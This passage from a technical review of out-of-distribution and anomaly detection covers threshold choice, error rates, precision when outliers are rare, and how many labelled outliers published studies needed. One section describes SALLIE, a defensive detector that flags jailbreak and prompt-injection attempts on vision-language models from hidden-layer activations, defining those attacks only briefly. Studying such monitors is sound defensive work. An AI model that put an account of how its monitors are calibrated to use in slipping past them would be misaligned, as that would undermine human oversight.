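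They also tested two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on CIFAR-10. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. Each detector used one threshold for all outliers, set first at the 95th percentile of in-distribution scores and then at the point where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate on CIFAR-100, which served as validation outliers. The second threshold gave a false alarm rate of 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP.

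| Detector | Outliers | AUC | AUTC | Miss rate, ID percentile | Miss rate, CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 0.991 | 0.34 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 0.979 | 0.35 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 0.899 | 0.40 | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 0.974 | 0.26 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | LSUN | 0.991 | 0.16 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 0.991 | 0.18 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

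When the threshold is set at a percentile of the in-distribution (ID) scores, ODIN misses 4% of one set of outliers and 51% of another at the same false alarm rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that each detector's miss rate changed most between thresholds on the outliers where its AUTC was worst. Its AUC was also worst on those outliers, so the AUTC adds no information in this case. On TinyImageNet, AUC and AUTC rank the detectors differently, and the miss rate changed more for SNGP, which has the better AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues advise reporting both error rates at one threshold, chosen without the test outliers and kept the same for all of them, and this advice applies whichever measure is used.

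### AUC beside accuracy

Recent studies of one-class SVM and Isolation Forest on neural-network features seldom report accuracy as well as AUC. *Comparison of anomaly detection and supervised learning for acute myeloid leukemia* (Sezen, Priyaa and colleagues, 2026) reports both, but its detectors use five laboratory measurements of individual cells instead of neural-network features. The outliers are blasts, immature cells that multiply in leukaemia. The one-class SVM was trained only on non-blast cells, the Isolation Forest on a mixture with about 6% blasts, and a supervised random forest on labelled cells of both kinds. Sezen and colleagues used labelled data to choose all three thresholds, maximising F1 in cross-validation, and then applied them to two samples from a separate collection, one taken at diagnosis and one at follow-up.

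Some of the published AUCs need correcting. On the diagnosis sample, the SVM flagged 73% of blasts and accepted 77% of other cells. A random blast and a random other cell are therefore both classified correctly with probability 0.73 × 0.77 = 0.56, so the AUC must be at least 0.56, but the published value is 0.16. The scores probably had the wrong sign when the AUC was computed, since scikit-learn gives normal inputs higher scores. Values marked with an asterisk are one minus the published ones.

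| Sample | Blasts | Detector | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 6% | Isolation Forest | 0.96 | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.58 |
| Cross-validation | 17% | One-class SVM | 0.94 | 87.1% | 83.4% | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation | 17% | Supervised | 0.99 | 97.0% | 83.4% | 0.91 |
| Diagnosis | 41% | Isolation Forest | 0.79* | 58.4% | 59% | 0.09 |
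| Diagnosis | 41% | One-class SVM | 0.84* | 77.7% | 59% | 0.73 |
| Diagnosis | 41% | Supervised | 0.99 | 97.1% | 59% | 0.97 |
| Follow-up | 1% | Isolation Forest | 0.96* | 92.9% | 99% | 0.19 |
| Follow-up | 1% | One-class SVM | 0.97* | 77.2% | 99% | 0.08 |
| Follow-up | 1% | Supervised | 0.998 | 98.5% | 99% | 0.59 |

In cross-validation, the Isolation Forest had an AUC of 0.96, but its accuracy was no higher than that of a detector that never flags anything. Its false alarm rate was about 4% in cross-validation and, on the new samples, 4% at diagnosis and 7% at follow-up. Its miss rate was 32% in cross-validation, 95% at diagnosis and 18% at follow-up. A threshold can therefore keep a roughly steady false alarm rate while its miss rate varies widely, even when labelled outliers helped to set it.

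On the follow-up sample, a local outlier factor detector had the highest accuracy, 98.9%, but missed almost every blast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), a study of protein–drug complexes, warns that tuning thresholds for F1 on an even mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can also make weak detectors look good.

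 Flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are outliers, and 0.02 when one in a hundred is.

### When outliers are rare

As the study of molecular complexes also notes, making outliers rarer changes precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, but leaves the AUC as it was. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD,

precision = π × (1 − miss rate)/[π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false alarm rate].

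Suppose a detector has a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, and 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. It flags 90 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, so about 15% of the 585 flagged inputs are OOD.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of flagged inputs that are OOD |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The leukaemia follow-up sample shows the same effect in real data. About 1% of its cells were blasts. Precision was 11% for the Isolation Forest, 4% for the one-class SVM and 42% for the supervised detector, which had an AUC of 0.998.

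If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector misses 10% of them, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. A conformal threshold can be set for that rate with as few as 109 ID calibration inputs, but the realised rate would then have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, as large as the target itself. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.09 points takes about 11,000 ID inputs.

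## Experiments on how many labelled outliers are needed

A developer needs labelled outliers to measure a detector's miss rate, because it can't be measured on in-distribution inputs. The developer can use these outliers either to set a single threshold on the existing outlier score or to train the detector, which changes the score. Most published experiments study training. The number of outliers needed to set a threshold follows largely from ordinary sampling theory.

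### Sample sizes for a threshold

Suppose the threshold is already fixed and it catches a share p of all outliers. In a random sample of n labelled outliers, the share caught has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard deviations of p. To estimate p to within a margin e, the developer therefore needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e².

If the detector catches 80% of outliers, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 246 labelled outliers (3.84 × 0.16/0.0025), and estimating it to within 10 points requires 62.

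A detector that catches all 30 outliers in a sample may still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no miss among 30 outliers is (1 − m)^30, which is 5% when m is 9.5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 outliers without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

These numbers assume that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the labelled outliers. A threshold chosen because it works well on a sample tends to do better on that sample than on new data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality holds for all thresholds at once, so it also covers a threshold chosen this way. With n labelled outliers, the probability that the sample miss rate differs from the true miss rate by more than e at some threshold is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2e²).

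| What the developer wants to know, with 95% confidence | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at one fixed threshold, if 80% are caught | 246 | 62 |
| Miss rate at one fixed threshold, worst case (50% caught) | 385 | 97 |
| Miss rate at every threshold | 738 | 185 |

Fewer labelled outliers are needed if the limit on the miss rate only has to hold on average over possible samples. The conformal rule described earlier gives this guarantee when the roles of inliers and outliers are reversed. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 labelled outliers, a new outlier has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below it, so the average miss rate is 5%. However, there is a 14% chance that any one sample of 19 gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%.

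Choosing a good threshold takes far fewer outliers than measuring how well it performs. Suppose that ID scores are normal with mean 0, OOD scores are normal with mean 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and half the inputs are OOD. The best threshold is 2, with a detection error of 2.3%. A developer who knows everything but the OOD mean, and estimates that from five labelled outliers, will typically set the threshold about 0.22 too high or too low. The error rises only to 2.5%, because the changes in misses and false alarms largely offset each other. But the miss rate is 1.3% if the threshold is too low and 3.8% if it is too high, and five outliers are too few to tell which. Real scores rarely follow such simple distributions, so five outliers would often be too few to choose a good threshold.

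All these calculations assume that the labelled outliers are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. A hundred frames from one faulty camera are not independent, so they provide closer to one outlier's worth of information than a hundred. The calculations also don't limit the miss rate on a new kind of outlier. Finding outliers takes more work than labelling them. If 1% of inputs are OOD, someone has to inspect about 24,600 random inputs to find 246.

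### Thresholds from expert feedback

Labelling mostly the inputs that the detector flags can reduce the labelling work, since an expert may have to review those inputs anyway. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that uses these labels to set the detector's threshold and leaves its score unchanged. They built it because the usual rule, which sets the threshold for 5% false alarms, gave miss rates of 60% to 96% on a standard benchmark. The system aims to keep the miss rate (which the paper calls "FPR") at or below 5% while flagging as few inputs as possible.

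The system begins by flagging everything, so an expert labels every input. Later it works as follows:

1. The expert labels each flagged input, and each accepted input with a small probability p.
2. The system estimates the miss rate at every candidate threshold from the outliers found so far. An outlier that turned up among the accepted inputs counts 1/p times, to make up for those that nobody checked.
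3. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the highest threshold whose total is at most 5%.

The right threshold for this purpose depends only on the scores of outliers, so it stays the same if outliers become rarer or ID inputs change. Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate such a threshold with the two normal distributions used above, where missing 5% of outliers means flagging 0.9% of ID inputs.

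The margin has to hold at every threshold and at every moment, which makes it wide. With N labelled outliers, all found while the system still flags everything, it is

√((3/N) × [2 ln ln(3N/2) + ln(2L/δ)]),

where L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With L = 100 and δ = 0.05, the margin does not shrink to 5 points until N is about 15,500. Until then the system cannot approve any threshold for a 5% cap, even if a threshold has missed no outlier at all. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz figure for a single check is 738, so about twenty times as many labels go towards monitoring continuously and towards the formula's cautious constants.

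The number of labelled outliers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the cap on the miss rate, so a 5% cap takes about four times as many as a 10% cap. If outliers become ten times rarer, collecting enough of them takes at least ten times longer. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that their method kept the miss rate at or below 5% in simulations and on image benchmarks. The guarantee assumes that the outliers do not change. The team also tested streams whose distribution changes partway, using only a recent window of labels. In these streams, the miss rate can exceed the cap until enough new labels arrive.

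*ASAT* (2025) extends the idea by using the same labels to update both the score and the threshold. It keeps the same kind of guarantee and flags fewer ID inputs than the methods it was compared with. It also assumes the experts' labels are correct and the distributions stay fixed.

### Moving only the threshold on a hidden-state detector

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, come closest to separating the two uses of labels. Their detector, built for language models that accept images, looks for jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. It reads the model's hidden-layer activations at the last position of the input, finds the most similar stored examples at each layer, and computes the share that are malicious. The outlier score is the average of these shares over a range of layers. The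 detector is supervised, because the stored examples include about 20,000 malicious inputs as well as 45,000 ordinary ones.

Azov and colleagues compared three ways of configuring it. The "shared" version uses the same settings and threshold for every model. The "threshold-only" version keeps the settings but picks a new threshold for each model. The "fully calibrated" version also picks the number of neighbours, the compression of the features and the range of layers. These are the F1 scores on new data:

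| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

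For Phi-3.5 on images, the only change was lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.68, which raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.99. The lower threshold gave no false alarms on the test set, so the higher one cannot have given any. These F1 scores therefore mean that the detector caught a third of the attacks at the old threshold and 98% at the new one. Its ranking was already almost perfect before the change. For Gemma-3 on images, the new threshold was nearly identical to the old one, and only a different choice of settings helped.

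The gain for Phi-3.5 did not depend on labelled attacks, however. Azov and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise misses while flagging at most 0.1% of ordinary validation inputs. Lowering a threshold can only reduce misses, so the best choice is always the lowest threshold that meets this limit, which depends only on the ordinary inputs. This is in effect the percentile rule from the previous section. The validation set also held over 5,000 malicious inputs, but they affected only the choice of other settings in the fully calibrated version.

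The rule shares the percentile rule's weaknesses. For SmolVLM2 on text, no threshold met the limit, so the table gives the result for the threshold with the fewest false alarms. Among the fully calibrated versions, the false alarm rate on new data was 6% for Gemma-3 on text and 11% for Phi-3.5 on images, compared with the 0.1% allowed in validation.

### Training with a share of the anomalies labelled

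Experiments on the other use of labels are mostly older. The largest is *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which tested 30 detectors on 57 datasets and varied the labelled share of training anomalies from 1% to 100%. The rest of the training data, including the other anomalies, stayed unlabelled. Fourteen detectors used no labels, nine were ordinary classifiers, and seven were semi-supervised, most of them designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies.

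With 1% of anomalies labelled, most of the semi-supervised detectors had a higher average AUC than the best unsupervised one. Most ordinary classifiers needed 10% to do so. With 1% labelled, the median AUC was 0.76 for the semi-supervised detectors and 0.61 for the classifiers. With 5%, the medians were 0.81 and 0.73. With plenty of labels, the two groups performed about equally well.

In *Feature Encoding with AutoEncoders for Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021) feed an autoencoder's compressed code to a second network, together with the size and direction of the reconstruction error. The system learns mostly from normal data and uses the few labelled anomalies only to learn which departures from normal matter. This may explain why semi-supervised methods need fewer labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network trained directly on a handful of anomalies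 tends to memorise them.

The label budgets are given as percentages, but they amount to few labelled anomalies. Han and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, so the number of labelled anomalies can be calculated from the dataset's size. The table shows this number for four of their ten sets of image and text embeddings, along with the AUCs that a labelled detector has to beat. The image embeddings come from a ResNet18 and the text ones from BERT.

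| Embeddings | Labels at 1% | Labels at 10% | One-class SVM | Isolation Forest | Best unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 2 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 2 | 22 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| News articles (text) | 3 or 4 | 35 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Film reviews (text) | 3 or 4 | 35 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

On film reviews, no unsupervised detector does better than chance, so almost any useful label would be enough for a supervised detector to beat them. Unsupervised detectors do much better on the clothing pictures, so they would be harder to beat there. The 1% and 10% figures are averages over all 57 datasets, 47 of which are ordinary tables of measurements, so the share of labelled outliers needed for embeddings alone could be quite different.

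The kind of anomaly also mattered when Han and colleagues tested detectors on artificial anomalies made from the tabular datasets. When the anomalies formed tight clusters away from the normal data, a few labels were enough to beat every unsupervised detector, because each labelled anomaly resembled many others. If the anomalies were instead scattered around the normal data, nearly all the detectors given labels did worse than local outlier factor, even with every training anomaly labelled. This comparison slightly favours the unsupervised detectors, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best one for each kind of anomaly.

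When 5% of the labels were wrong, the median AUC fell by only about 2% for both groups of detectors that used labels.

### From one outlier image to 256

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tested how many training outliers are needed. Like Ruff and colleagues in the transfer tests, they used one class as normal and random web photographs as training outliers. They compared an ordinary two-class classifier with the "hypersphere" version, training both networks from scratch.

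On thirty ImageNet classes, the ordinary classifier needed about 256 random outliers to beat the best earlier method, which had an AUC of 0.916 without using any. The hypersphere network did better with very few outliers, but the classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

They also trained on a single outlier image, using an evolutionary search to find the most and least helpful one for each class:

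| Normal images | Outlier used | Hypersphere network | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Most helpful | 0.777 | 0.699 |
| CIFAR-10 | Least helpful | 0.433 | 0.316 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Most helpful | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Least helpful | 0.392 | 0.263 |

The well-known 0.793 was reached with one training outlier, but finding that outlier took a large number of labelled ones, because the search judged each candidate by its AUC on the test set. A developer with a single outlier cannot tell whether it is a good one, and a bad one makes the detector worse than guessing. For the hypersphere network, training on the best single image worked about as well as training on 32 random ones. On ImageNet, the gap between the best and worst image was 40 points for this network and 49 for the classifier, so the hypersphere network is somewhat less sensitive to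 the choice.

When all classes but one were normal, which is closer to the usual OOD problem, both networks needed more outliers to do well. For defects in manufactured objects, the number of web photographs used as outliers hardly mattered. Even the full collection gave AUCs of only about 0.66 to 0.70, compared with about 0.99 for the best specialised method, because pictures of unrelated things give little information about defects such as a scratch on a screw.

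Pretrained features can remove most of the need for labelled outliers when they already separate the normal class from everything else. Liznerski and colleagues also used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, and scored each picture by whether it matched the name of the normal class better than the word "something". With no further training images, the AUC on the thirty ImageNet classes was 0.9988, and fine-tuning with outliers raised it to only 0.9990. On handwritten digits, which CLIP handles poorly, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.96.

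### Five to seven labelled faults

In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small recurrent network, STAND, on between 1 and 15 labelled fault events from server measurements and from a water-treatment plant. They reported that STAND needed 5 to 7 events to match unsupervised networks.

That figure is based on CCE, a measure of how certain and consistent a detector's scores are. On the water-treatment data, STAND's CCE rose from −1.8 with one event to 16.7 with seven and about 31 with 13 to 15. But in the paper's main comparison, five unsupervised networks have a CCE between 37 and 39 on the same plant. The test periods may differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that STAND breaks even at seven events on this plant.

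A second experiment on the server data measures AUC. PCA here is principal component analysis used as an unsupervised detector, and CATCH is an unsupervised neural network.

| Labelled events | STAND | PCA | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 35 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

With 12 events, STAND scores higher than CATCH on this measure but lower than PCA, which it passes somewhere between 12 and 23 events. Both unsupervised detectors score higher than STAND with 12 events when averaged over the paper's six measures. The test period shrinks as the training period grows, so part of the change between rows may come from different test data.

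### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many labelled outliers are needed range from one to several hundred, partly because the experiments count different units. The 12 fault events in the server data, for example, cover about 1,170 labelled readings. Counting events is better because readings from one fault resemble each other, but 12 events and 12 images don't provide the same amount of information.

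The unsupervised baselines also differ. Beating a detector that barely exceeds chance on film reviews is much easier than beating one with an AUC of 0.916 on ImageNet. The supervised detectors also had different amounts to learn from the labels. Liznerski and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, while many of the detectors that Han and colleagues tested on embeddings only had to learn a boundary between fixed feature vectors. Setting a threshold on a fixed score means choosing only one number, so a handful of outliers may be enough to place it tolerably if the score already ranks inputs well.

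As in the transfer tests, a few labelled outliers help more when the outliers are similar to each other or the in-distribution data vary little, and they may not help with new kinds of outlier.

None of these training experiments measures how many labelled outliers are needed to set a threshold. Han and colleagues and Liznerski and colleagues judge detectors by how they rank inputs, and Zhong and colleagues calculate F1 at the threshold that works best on the test data. Azov and colleagues move a threshold on a fixed score, but they never vary the number of labelled attacks, and those labels did not affect the threshold. In the expert-feedback system, labels accumulate while the score stays fixed, but the system is designed to guarantee a limit on misses, which takes far more labels than a good estimate of the threshold.

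The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could take a fitted one-class SVM or Isolation Forest, draw 5, 10, 30 or 100 labelled outliers at random, set the threshold from their scores and those of a set of in-distribution inputs, and measure the detection error on new inputs. Repeating the draw many times would show how much the error varies with the outliers drawn, and testing on a second kind of outlier would show how well the threshold transfers.
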